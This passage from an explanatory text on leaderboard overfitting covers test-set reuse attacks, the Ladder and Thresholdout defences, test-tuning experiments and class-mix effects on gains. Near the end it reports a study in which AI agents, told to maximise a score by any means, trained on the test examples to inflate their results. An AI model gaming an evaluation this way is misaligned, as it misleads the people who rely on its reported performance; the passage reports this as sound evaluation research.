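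A real competitor would start from a good model instead of coin tosses. Suppose the model is effectively guessing between two labels on 800 of the 4,000 examples, and the competitor can tell which ones. Running the attack on those 800 with 100 submissions raises accuracy on them by 11 points, which raises the overall score on the public test set by 2.2 points. That is a respectable gain on many benchmarks, but none of it would carry over to new data.

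More classes make the attack harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that an attacker with no prior knowledge needs at least about $m$ times as many submissions to get the same inflation from a test set with $m$ classes, as long as the number of submissions is small compared with $n/m$. They also attacked the ImageNet benchmark, which has 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, using a standard model's predictions. One strategy considered only the classes that the model ranked highest for each image, which reduces the problem to a two-class one if two classes are kept per image. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. For an attacker with no prior knowledge, the formula above gives a gain of 10 points from the same number of submissions on a two-class test set of 50,000 examples.

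An ordinary analysis can accidentally exploit a test set in the same way as submitting 1,000 random labellings. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 attributes that are pure noise. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, uses the test data to confirm each correlation, and builds a classifier in which the 500 strongest attributes vote. The classifier scored over 63% on the same test data, although its true accuracy was 50%. Its accuracy on the training data was about the same, so comparing the two scores would not have raised suspicion.

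### Submission caps, rounding and private splits

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, limits how often teams can submit and rounds the scores it shows. Blum and Hardt found little theory behind either practice.

Capping submissions reduces the inflation, which grows with $\sqrt{k}$, but the cap must be very tight to stop a deliberate attack. Solving $\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{k/n} = 0.01$ gives $n \approx 1{,}000k$, so keeping the attack's inflation to one percentage point takes about 1,000 test examples per allowed submission. A test set of 4,000 examples would allow four submissions. A cap that strict would also stop honest competitors from learning much.

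Rounding is an even weaker defence. The attacker only needs to know roughly which labellings did better than average, and Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as each displayed score is within $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the exact one. For 4,000 examples, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle's leaderboard rounded to the nearest 0.00001, which would give no protection for any test set smaller than ten billion examples. Rounding much more coarsely than 1.6 points would also hide most genuine gains, and it might not stop the attack, because an attacker whose score is close to a rounding boundary can see the displayed score change when the exact score changes only slightly.

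Private splits give more protection. Blum and Hardt's simulation used 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which ones. The final vote scored far above 50% on those 4,000 but only about 50% on the other 8,000, because no displayed score had depended on them.

The protection works only if the final ranking excludes the public examples. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants strictly on examples for which the organiser never reported accuracy. If the organiser instead scored the 1,000-submission attack on all 12,000 labels, the attack would get 55.2%, about five points above chance, without any predictive skill.

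A private split also has drawbacks. Every example kept private is one fewer for the public leaderboard, which makes the public scores noisier, and those scores remain as easy to inflate as before. The split prevents entrants from adapting their submissions to the private scores, but the organiser still uses those scores to pick the winner. If twenty equally good finalists compete on 750 private clips, and exactly one of any two finalists is right on 6% of the clips, the winner's private score is again about 1.2 points too high.

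Private splits also let researchers measure how much the public scores were inflated, as Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) did for over one hundred Kaggle competitions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted a public leaderboard that stays accurate however competitors use it. Earlier work had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can keep giving accurate answers about many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen classifiers. They therefore had to give up on scoring every submission accurately, but a leaderboard only has to show the best score so far.

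The *Ladder* works with a fixed margin $\eta$:

1. Compute the new submission's score on the test set.
2. If it beats the displayed best by more than $\eta$, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again and reveal nothing about the new score.

With a margin of one point, four submissions that score 75.3, 75.9, 76.6 and 77.4 would produce the displays 75, 75, 77 and 77.

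The guarantee concerns the *leaderboard error*, the largest difference at any time between the displayed best and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. For $k$ submissions and a suitable margin, it is with high probability at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The proof counts possible histories, as before. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the displayed best can rise by $\eta$ at most $1/\eta$ times. Everything a competitor saw can be reconstructed from when those rises happened and what score was displayed after each one. The logarithm of the number of possible histories is therefore about $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln(k/\eta)$, compared with $k \ln n$ for exact scores.

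An online guide to the proof, *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions*, shows where the cube root comes from. The displayed score can be off by the margin $\eta$ plus a statistical error $\varepsilon$, and Hoeffding's inequality requires $2\varepsilon^2 n$ to be at least about $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln(k/\eta)$. A smaller margin allows more histories, which makes $\varepsilon$ larger. Setting the two errors equal gives $2\eta^3 n \approx \ln(k/\eta)$.

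The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, but the guarantee is weak for a test set of ordinary size. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the explicit bound with the best choice of margin guarantees an error below about 22 points with 95% confidence, which is more than the 15 points the random-label attack achieves with no defence. Guaranteeing an error below 2 points would require about 5.7 million examples.

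For practical use, Blum and Hardt therefore proposed a version that sets its own margin, displaying a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. On 750 clips, 6% of them discordant, one standard error is 6.7 clips, so mixup's gain of seven clips would have been just enough to appear on the leaderboard, while random erasing's gain of one would not. They call the test heuristic because it assumes independence, which is lost when people use earlier scores to choose what to submit next.

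Even so, this version worked well in simulation. Blum and Hardt adapted the random-label attack to it by voting only over labellings that set a new record, and the inflation was only about as large as that from the best single random labelling. Each record makes the next one rarer by a constant factor, so $k$ random labellings set only about $\ln k$ records, and the vote combines very few labellings.

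Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rerun a real Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. In the private top ten, the only change was that the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped. Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but its protection against overfitting has to be judged from the simulated attack. The competition also shows that a lead at the top can mean little. On the private data, only two of the nine submissions ranked behind the public leader differed significantly from it after Blum and Hardt corrected for making nine comparisons.

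Hardt used a randomised version of the Ladder to make the error shrink as $n^{-0.4}$ rather than $n^{-1/3}$ (*Climbing a shaky ladder*, 2017). Halving the error then takes 5.7 times as much test data instead of eight times as much. Blum and Hardt proved that no leaderboard can beat $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$. At that rate, halving the error would take four times as much data.

The guarantee assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant holds $M$ accounts, the Ladder needs about $M/\varepsilon^3$ test examples, up to logarithmic factors, to keep its error below $\varepsilon$, so ten accounts require about ten times as much data. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which makes the number of accounts irrelevant.

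Releasing even less information gives usable guarantees for test sets of ordinary size. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents a variant that returns a single bit per submission, indicating whether it beat the best so far. They allowed 50 submissions and stopped after the seventh record. The first submission always sets a record, so the other six records can fall in $\binom{49}{6}$ ways, or about 14 million. With 5,000 test examples, this puts the first record's score within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh's within 4.7, with 95% confidence for all seven together.

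### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed their *reusable holdout* for a single analyst who also has training data. Their term "holdout" covers test data that the analyst consults again and again, which makes it a public test set in the sense used so far. The method, called *Thresholdout*, answers questions about averages, such as the share of examples that a classifier gets right:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
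2. Compare the difference between them with a threshold $T$, after adding random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
4. If it is above, return the holdout average with noise added, and take one unit from a budget $B$. Once the budget is gone, stop answering.

The noise gives the answers *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any single example in the holdout set barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. Researchers first developed this property to protect personal data. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on the peculiarities of the holdout examples, so a classifier built using the answers should score about as well on the population as on the holdout set.

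For $k$ questions, an error of at most $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\beta$, the required number of holdout examples is of order

$$\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(k/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

Even questions fixed in advance would need the first factor. The second is needed because analysts can choose questions based on earlier answers, and it depends on how often they overfit, not on how many questions they ask. The number of questions can even be exponential in $n$, as long as $B$ grows more slowly than $n^2$.

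That expression omits large constants. Taken literally, the proof requires about 69 million holdout examples to keep 1,000 answers within 5 points when the budget is 10 and the failure probability is 5%. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those values for direct use. In their experiment with noise attributes, they used 10,000 examples, a threshold of 4 points and much less noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting that had produced the 63%. When they made 20 of the 10,000 attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

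Thresholdout is poorly suited to judging small gains because it reports a classifier's training accuracy whenever that is within the threshold of its holdout accuracy. The reported accuracy can be off by up to 4 points, so two classifiers that differ by one point on the holdout set could come out in either order. A neural network that gets nearly all of its training examples right but only 90% of the holdout examples would have a gap above the threshold and use up a unit of budget on every question. The proof also holds if the first average comes from another data set, so developers could use validation data instead of training data.

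### Leaderboards that report several criteria

The Ladder works because a single best score can't rise often. Many current benchmarks for language models report a score for each of several tasks, and users can weight the tasks as they like. Allouah and Duchi asked what happens to the Ladder's protection in that setting.

In their setup, each submission has an error rate on each of $d$ criteria. At every round a user chooses how to weight the criteria, and the leaderboard reports only the best weighted average so far. Suppose the criteria are two tasks, and three models are submitted in turn, with error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The second model becomes the best for a user who weights the tasks equally, with an average of 40% against the first model's 50%. The third becomes the best for a user who cares only about the second task. Each new model leads by a clear margin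 under some weighting, although none beats another on both tasks.

Allouah and Duchi define *frontier capacity* as the largest number of successive models that could each beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With a single score and a margin of 5 points, the capacity is 21. With ten criteria that users may view only one at a time, it is 201. If users may choose any weighted average, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

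When the capacity is large, the Ladder no longer protects the test set by withholding the scores of submissions that don't take the lead. An attacker can prepare a long list of models that each lead under some weighting, and modify each one so that a small change in its score gives the answer to a different question about the test data. Every submission is a new leader, so the leaderboard reports every score and the attacker learns every answer. The table below gives the number of test examples needed to keep the reported values accurate to a fixed tolerance over $k$ submissions.

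| What the leaderboard reports | Test examples needed |
|---|---|
| Best score so far, one criterion | about $\log k$ |
| Best weighted average so far, fixed number of criteria | about $\log k$, times a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of criteria |
| Best weighted average so far, at least a constant times $\log k$ criteria | about $\sqrt{k}$ |
| Exact score of every submission | about $k$ |

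An organiser who adds noise can estimate the score of every submission with about $\sqrt{k}$ examples. So once there are enough criteria, showing only the best models doesn't reduce the number of examples needed compared with showing noisy scores for all of them. The $\sqrt{k}$ requirement holds even if the leaderboard names an approximately best model without giving its score, because an attacker can recover a model's score by binary search, comparing it with models whose scores are known. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use it to work out how many criteria are too many for a particular benchmark.

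Allouah and Duchi also give a defence that comes close to these limits. Their *Frontier Ladder* retains a new model's scores only if, under some permitted weighting, the model beats every retained model by a margin. It adds noise to both the decision and the scores. The easiest way to reduce the data it needs is to permit fewer weightings, but some users then lose the comparison they prefer.

To test whether the weakness matters on real data, they attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their submissions were routers, programs that pass each question to one of two existing models according to a random rule. After thousands of submissions, they combined the promising rules by majority vote, as in the random-label attack. One version of the leaderboard revealed a router's overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed its score on each task unless an earlier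 submission did at least as well on every task and better on one.

They counted a false winner whenever the final router ranked first against the real models on the reused data but not on held-out data. This happened in 95.2% of trials on average with task scores, and in 48.5% with overall records. The final router never ranked first on the held-out data. Requiring a margin helped much more when there was only one score. On HELM Capabilities, which has five tasks, a margin of half a point cut the rate from 56.0% to 8.4% for overall records, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% for task scores.

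These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. To find out, they suggest tracing which comparisons developers respond to and checking whether the resulting gains persist on fresh samples.

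## How much tuning on a test set inflates scores in practice

Many developers tune on a test set, though few set out to attack one. *Test-tuning* means choosing settings, such as the learning rate, by how well the model scores on the same test set used for the reported results. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known examples, including PyTorch's official training script for ImageNet and RoBERTa, a widely used language model. The PyTorch script scores the network on the validation images after each pass through the training data and keeps the best version, and researchers commonly report accuracy on those same images. RoBERTa's developers kept the version that scored best on GLUE's development data and reported results on the same data.

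### An experiment with 36,000 models

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much this inflates accuracy on five benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and so does MNIST-1D, a set of short one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. The other three are yes-or-no language tasks: MRPC, RTE and CoLA, where a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They took eight models for each benchmark and repeated these steps 30 times per model:

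1. Draw a training set from the pooled data by sampling with replacement. This leaves out about 37% of the examples on average. Split those at random into a validation half and a test half.
2. Draw 30 configurations at random, each with its own learning rate, random seed and other settings.
3. Train the model with each configuration and score it on both halves.
4. Find the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. Subtract the first one's test score from the second one's.

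That makes 7,200 trained models per benchmark and 36,000 in all. The design is paired, because both selection rules choose from the same 30 trained models. Any difference in their test scores can therefore only come from one rule using the test half to choose and the other not.

The inflation is the average amount in step 4 by which the test-tuned choice outscores the validation-tuned choice on the test half. The two halves are the same size and come from the same random split, so neither rule picks better models than the other on average. The validation-tuned choice's test score is unbiased because nobody used the test half to pick it.

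Fregonara and colleagues report that tuning on the test set gave significantly higher scores than tuning on the validation set for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The design makes this almost inevitable, because the test-tuned score can never be the lower of the two, so the size of the gap is more informative than its existence.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Inflation, range over eight models (points) | Average inflation (points) | Average inflation (test examples) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
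|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.12 | 13 | 0.21–0.29 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.62 | 11 | 0.76–0.97 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.28 | 10 | 1.21–1.41 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.13 | 8 | 1.76–2.54 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.80 | 9 | 1.75–2.73 |

Tuning on the test set added roughly ten correct answers on every benchmark. That raised accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by nearly two points on RTE.

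The inflation on CIFAR-10 is less than half of what the best-of-$k$ formula gives for 30 equally accurate configurations. If each pair disagreed on 4.5% of the images, as Jordan's networks did, the best of 30 would score 0.29 points too high. Real configurations differ in true accuracy, so only a few have a realistic chance of scoring highest. The gap was zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because both rules had picked the same configuration. On MRPC this happened in only 13% of runs.

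Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images. The validation-tuned configurations averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so none of the inflation carried over. Tuning on CIFAR-10.1 itself raised the average to 86.55%. This increase of about 0.4 points is over three times the inflation on the original test halves, and the formula $\sqrt{d/2n}$ may explain the difference. CIFAR-10.1 has fewer than a fifth as many images, and the models' error rate on it is more than twice as high. If the discordant share $d$ grows in proportion to the error rate, the inflation should grow by a factor of about 3.5.

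### What happens to the comparison between models

Tuning on the test set does the most harm when only one model in a comparison is tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues averaged each model's 30 runs, then compared each model's test-tuned score with the validation-tuned scores of its seven rivals. Of the 40 models, 18 overtook at least one rival. Fregonara and colleagues also cite an audit by Koleiev and colleagues (2026), in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

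This inflation is large enough to produce a typical published gain. On MRPC it averaged 1.28 points, about twice the 0.63-point average gain that Card and colleagues found in papers. The official MRPC test set is larger, with 1,725 pairs, but if inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the same tuning would still add about 0.8 points there.

Using test-tuned scores for every model barely changed the rankings. The order of the eight models stayed the same on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, and one pair of neighbours swapped places on each of the other two benchmarks. The top-ranked model stayed the same on all five. Inflation was similar across models, so most of it cancelled out in the differences between their scores. But on RTE and MRPC, weaker models tended to gain more from test-tuning, which shrank those differences by about 9%.

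Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing test-tuned models with each other is reasonable, as long as researchers disclose the tuning. That is a fair conclusion for models whose scores are as far apart as theirs. The eight CIFAR-10 models span 3.0 points and the eight RTE models span 14.6, so inflation that varies by a tenth of a point, or even by one point, is unlikely to change their order. Only one CIFAR-10 model overtook another when it alone was test-tuned, and it had been only 0.03 points behind. A second model fell 0.01 points short of doing so. Fregonara and colleagues say the CIFAR-10 rankings are no evidence that test-tuning is harmless, because those models kept their order even in the unfair comparison.

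Many published gains are closer to 0.03 points than to 3. When a researcher adds a new component to an existing network, the two versions may differ by less than the noise. That eight clearly different networks kept their ranking is little evidence about which version is better. For example, the models that swapped places on MRPC and CoLA differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points, with standard deviations between runs of 1.34 and 0.88.

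The rankings are also stable partly because they average over 30 runs, which few papers do. Within a single run, switching all eight models from validation-tuning to test-tuning reversed an average of 1.0 of the 28 pairs on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on MRPC. Even without test-tuning, two separate runs of the whole experiment ordered an average of 2.5 pairs differently on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on MRPC. So anyone who runs each model once on a small test set like MRPC's will get about a quarter of the comparisons in a different order next time.

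### Limits of the experiment

Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation small partly because it was below the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations. But each run drew new data, and sampling error explains most of that standard deviation. The coin-toss formula from earlier gives standard deviations of 0.23 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.35 for MRPC, both within the observed ranges. When two models are scored on the same test set, part of this noise cancels in the difference between their scores, but inflation in only one of the scores does not. Inflation also always has the same sign, so averaging 30 runs makes the noise more than five times smaller but does not reduce the inflation.

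The search was also less thorough than real development can be, since it tried only 30 configurations. Trying more would not by itself change much. By the best-of-$k$ formula, 1,000 equally accurate configurations would inflate the winner's score only 1.6 times as much as 30.

A more serious limit is that the random search chose each configuration without regard to earlier scores, whereas a developer uses those scores to decide what to try next. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that manual tuning, or search methods that learn from earlier trials, could inflate scores more. Scores had room to rise much further. The best models trained directly on the test half got at least 98.9% of it right, and test-tuning achieved less than a tenth of that possible increase.

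The experiment therefore measures one round of honest tuning by one team. It doesn't cover years of papers in which each team starts from the methods that scored best on the same test set, and it includes no audio benchmark.

### One competitor's large and small gains

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) records the manual tuning of the author's own entry in a Kaggle competition. Entrants had to measure muscle thickness and the length and angle of the muscle's fibre bundles from ultrasound images. The public leaderboard used 103 images and the private one 206. The score was an average error, so lower was better.

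Kooklan found 65 pairs of submissions that differed in a single change and compared how much each change moved the public and private scores. None of the decisions were based on the private score.

| Size of the change in the public score | Number of changes | Same direction on the private images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 (79%) |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| Below 0.003 | 21 | 12 (57%) |

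Large effects on the public score mostly carried over to the private score, but the smallest did so little more often than chance. One of the large effects came from correcting the pixel shape in some of the scanners' images, which had been stretched. Skipping this correction worsened the public score by 0.029 and the private score by 0.037.

The late adjustments did worst. Near the end of the competition, Kooklan tried 20 small ones, such as multiplying all lengths from one type of scanner by 1.03. Only 9 of them moved the private score in the same direction as the public score. The adjustments in the final entry improved the public score by 0.0092 but worsened the private score by 0.0003.

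We can estimate how much of this was noise. Suppose a change affects the error on each image by an amount with variance $s^2$. Its average effect on the public images then has variance $s^2/103$, and the difference between its public and private effects has variance

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{103}+\frac{1}{206}\right) = 1.5\,\frac{s^2}{103}.$$

The standard error of a public effect is the typical public–private difference multiplied by $\sqrt{2/3}$. That difference was 0.0103 for the late corrections, so the standard error was 0.0084. Most of the corrections had public effects of only 0.002 to 0.004. Kooklan estimates that for effects of that size, the public score correctly shows whether a correction helps or hurts only 60 to 70% of the time. The estimate is rough because it treats very different kinds of corrections as equally noisy.

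With a standard error of 0.0084, the best of 20 useless corrections would improve the public score by about 0.016 on average, so chance and selection are enough to explain the 0.0092 improvement. As a safeguard, Kooklan also prepared an entry with one global length adjustment instead of a separate one for each scanner, but chose the size of that adjustment on the same 103 images. This entry scored worse on the private images than the one with separate adjustments.

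Even large changes in the public score did not always carry over to the private score. Kooklan kept an old model because newer ones had worsened the public score by 0.014 and 0.009 in two tests, but the newer models did better on the private images both times. These results come from one person's entry, many of the 65 comparisons share a starting point, and the private score is noisy too, so the threshold of 0.01 shouldn't be applied to other competitions.

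### Older evidence from Kaggle

The largest survey of such competitions, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle normally splits the test data into public and private parts at random, so the two parts have the same distribution, and the average difference between their scores estimates the adaptive overfitting.

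Roelofs and colleagues found little adaptive overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points and was negative about as often as positive, whereas adaptive overfitting would have made it mostly positive. Five competitions had larger differences, and in each the test set was very small or the split was not random. In one of them, the test data were brain recordings from only seven people. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but typically of less than one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protecting against overfitting.

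Four of the competitions used audio, and none of them is among the outliers:

| Competition | Submissions | Public clips | Private clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Freesound Audio Tagging Challenge | 5,684 | 282 | 9,118 |
| Marinexplore and Cornell whale detection | 3,295 | 16,351 | 38,152 |
| ICML 2013 Whale Challenge | 1,005 | 7,641 | 17,828 |

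In the speech competition, the best submissions scored about a point higher on the private clips than on the public ones, whereas overfitting to the public clips would have made their private scores lower. All the public scores came from the same 3,171 clips, which could have been slightly harder by chance and so lowered every submission's public score.

A more recent survey, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together during a competition.

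These results concern scores and don't settle whether small gains carry over to new data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 survey as showing that public scores predict the private rank order remarkably well. But Roelofs and colleagues decided against studying rank changes, reasoning that when many entrants have nearly equal scores, noise alone can reorder them without any overfitting.

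The top of a leaderboard can change on new data even when scores overall hold up. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, which had close to 2,000 participants, the team that led on the public data finished eighth on the private data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes this to overfitting, since the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team's results peaked sharply on the public data, with no matching peak on the private data. When the test data were later resampled, the winner's lead proved solid, but second and third place could easily have been swapped.

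Agreement between public and private scores also can't rule out *leakage*, where the test data contain clues that would be missing in real use. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, consider leakage a worse problem than overfitting. In a competition to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of class, so entrants could tell a file's class from its timestamp. Using the timestamps raises the public and private scores equally but would not help on new recordings.

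Selective reporting can inflate a score even when nobody reuses a fixed test set. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A few companies could test several private variants there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The votes are new each time, but the best-of-$k$ calculation still applies. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would be too high by about two standard errors on average, and readers who saw only that score could not correct it.

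### Why the inflation is usually small

With 1,000 submissions, the random-label attack inflated a score by more than 15 points. Ordinary development seems to inflate scores by a point or two on small test sets and much less on large ones. Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point out that the models people submit tend to make the same mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they made mistakes independently.

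Because the models make similar mistakes, two models differ in whether they get an image right on 15% of images, instead of the 38% expected if their mistakes were independent. The best of 1,000 equally accurate models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images would then score 0.40 points too high, compared with 0.63 points if their mistakes were independent. The size of the test set matters more than this similarity. With 750 images and the same 15%, the best model would score 3.2 points too high.

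Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models someone could test on ImageNet and still have every score within one percentage point of its true value, with 95% confidence. The standard bound allows about 257,000 models, and accounting for the similarity between models raises this about fourfold. If we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number reaches 100 million. These figures are for models chosen in advance. When people choose models based on earlier test scores, nobody can observe how similar all the models they might have chosen would have been.

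Similarity protects scores better than it protects gains. When two models become more alike, the inflation from picking the best variant and the standard error of a gain shrink by the same factor:

$$\frac{\text{inflation of the best of } k}{\text{standard error of a gain}} = \frac{e_k\sqrt{d/2n}}{\sqrt{d/n}} = \frac{e_k}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

For 20 variants this is 1.3, regardless of $d$. A false gain between two very similar models is smaller in points but just as likely to look significant.

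Feldman and colleagues suggest that having many classes makes a benchmark harder to attack. They say their strongest attacks on ImageNet were sophisticated enough that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry one out by accident.

This probably matters for attacks that piece together the correct labels, but it can't be the main reason ordinary tuning does little harm. The inflation from picking the best of several models depends on $d$ and $n$, not directly on the number of classes. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, MNIST-1D and MRPC had test sets of almost the same size. The inflation was 1.13 points on MNIST-1D, which has ten classes, and 1.28 on MRPC, which has two. The models' accuracy also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no sign that the extra classes helped much. Many of the Kaggle competitions also had only two classes and showed little overfitting.

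A third explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. A researcher may have seen thousands of scores, but the final method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. A short description can hold only a little information about the test set, so it can't encode the correct labels of thousands of examples.

Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI agents, which have the advantage that a fresh copy remembers nothing of earlier work. They used eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, images and text, and gave three jobs to separate copies of Claude Opus:

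1. An explorer trained models and saw their scores on a set that served as its public test set. It ran for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A compressor read the record of this work and described the method in at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
3. A reproducer received only that description and the training data, and built a model from them.

They repeated the last two steps for each of the 41 models that had set a new record. In 38 cases, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short description left out necessary details. In one language-modelling run, a 16-token description was enough to reproduce a method with about 30 non-standard choices, but performance fell sharply with 8 tokens. Reproducers given no description only matched the explorer's first attempt, so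 the descriptions did convey useful information.

On all eight datasets, explorers that saw only the one-bit version of the Ladder did at least as well on held-out data as explorers that saw full scores. This suggests that the explorers relied on differences large enough to show up as a yes or no, and made little use of the small score fluctuations that an attack depends on.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail. They gave explorers access to the test examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Many began training on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on held-out data. None of these 38 could be reproduced from a description of up to 128 tokens. This reproduction test also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

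The result supports the idea that large inflation requires a long description, but it is less informative about small inflation. The 5% tolerance is relative, so for a model with 90% accuracy it is 4.5 points, and a reproducer could lose an entire one-point gain and still pass. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. With 5,000 test examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it only ensures that the score of a model built from a 32-token description is within about 20 points of its true value.

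A short description can also include a lucky choice. One token from a vocabulary of at least 1,000 is enough to identify which of 1,000 random seeds scored best on the test set. Rerunning the same code with that seed would give the same inflated score, and the description would be no longer than if the seed had been chosen without looking at test scores.

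## How a small difference in class mix changes a gain

A gain can fail to carry over even if both test sets are large and nobody has tuned on either, because the second set may contain a larger share of examples from classes that the new model handles worse than the old one does. The *class mix* is the share of test examples in each class. Accuracy is an average over classes weighted by those shares, so the effect of the class mix on a gain is easy to calculate.

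### The formula and its bound

Let $\pi_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the test set, and $r_k$ the model's *recall* on that class, meaning the fraction of its examples that the model gets right. Then accuracy is $\sum_k \pi_k r_k$. If the new model's recall on class $k$ is higher than the old one's by $\Delta_k$, the gain is

$$G = \sum_k \pi_k \Delta_k.$$

Now take a second set with shares $\pi'_k$, and suppose both models keep the same recall on every class. The gain changes by

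$$G' - G = \sum_k (\pi'_k - \pi_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

In a two-class example, the new model's recall is 4 points higher than the old model's on class 1 (94% versus 90%) and 3 points lower on class 2 (77% versus 80%).

| Mix (class 1 / class 2) | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 / 45 | 85.50 | 86.35 | +0.85 |
| 45 / 55 | 84.50 | 84.65 | +0.15 |
| 40 / 60 | 84.00 | 83.80 | −0.20 |

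The lead disappears once class 1 makes up less than three sevenths of the set, or about 43%. Both scores fall from the top row of the table to the bottom, but only because both models have lower recall on class 2. If the old model's recall had been 85% on both classes, its score would have stayed at 85% in every row, and the same changes in recall would have produced the same three gains.

The shares add up to one in both sets, so any share that one class gains, other classes lose. The *total variation distance* is the total share that moves:

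$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac12 \sum_k |\pi'_k - \pi_k|.$$

Moving a small share from class $j$ to class $i$ changes the gain by that share times $\Delta_i - \Delta_j$, which is never more than the largest $\Delta$ minus the smallest. Therefore

$$|G' - G| \le \mathrm{TV} \times \big(\max_k \Delta_k - \min_k \Delta_k\big).$$

With two classes, the change in the gain equals the share that moves from one class to the other multiplied by the difference between their recall changes. Going from 55/45 to 45/55 moves 10% of the share, and the recall changes are 7 points apart, so the gain falls by 0.7 points.

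The bound can rule out class mix as the explanation for a lost gain. The invented animal classifiers' gain fell by 1.6 points, from +1.5 to −0.1. Suppose the recall changes on the ten species ranged from −2 to +6 points. For class mix alone to explain the loss, at least 20% of the test data would have had to shift from some species to others. If only 3% had shifted, class mix could account for at most 0.24 points, and most of the loss would need another cause.

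Readers who know both models' recall on every class can use the exact formula instead of the bound. The bound is useful when those figures are unpublished, because a generous guess at the spread is enough. A spread measured on a test set is usually wider than the true spread because of sampling noise. With ten classes of 200 examples and a discordant share of 4.5%, the recall changes would range over about 4.6 points by chance, even if the true change were the same for every class.

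If recall differs between the two sets as well, the change in the gain has two parts:

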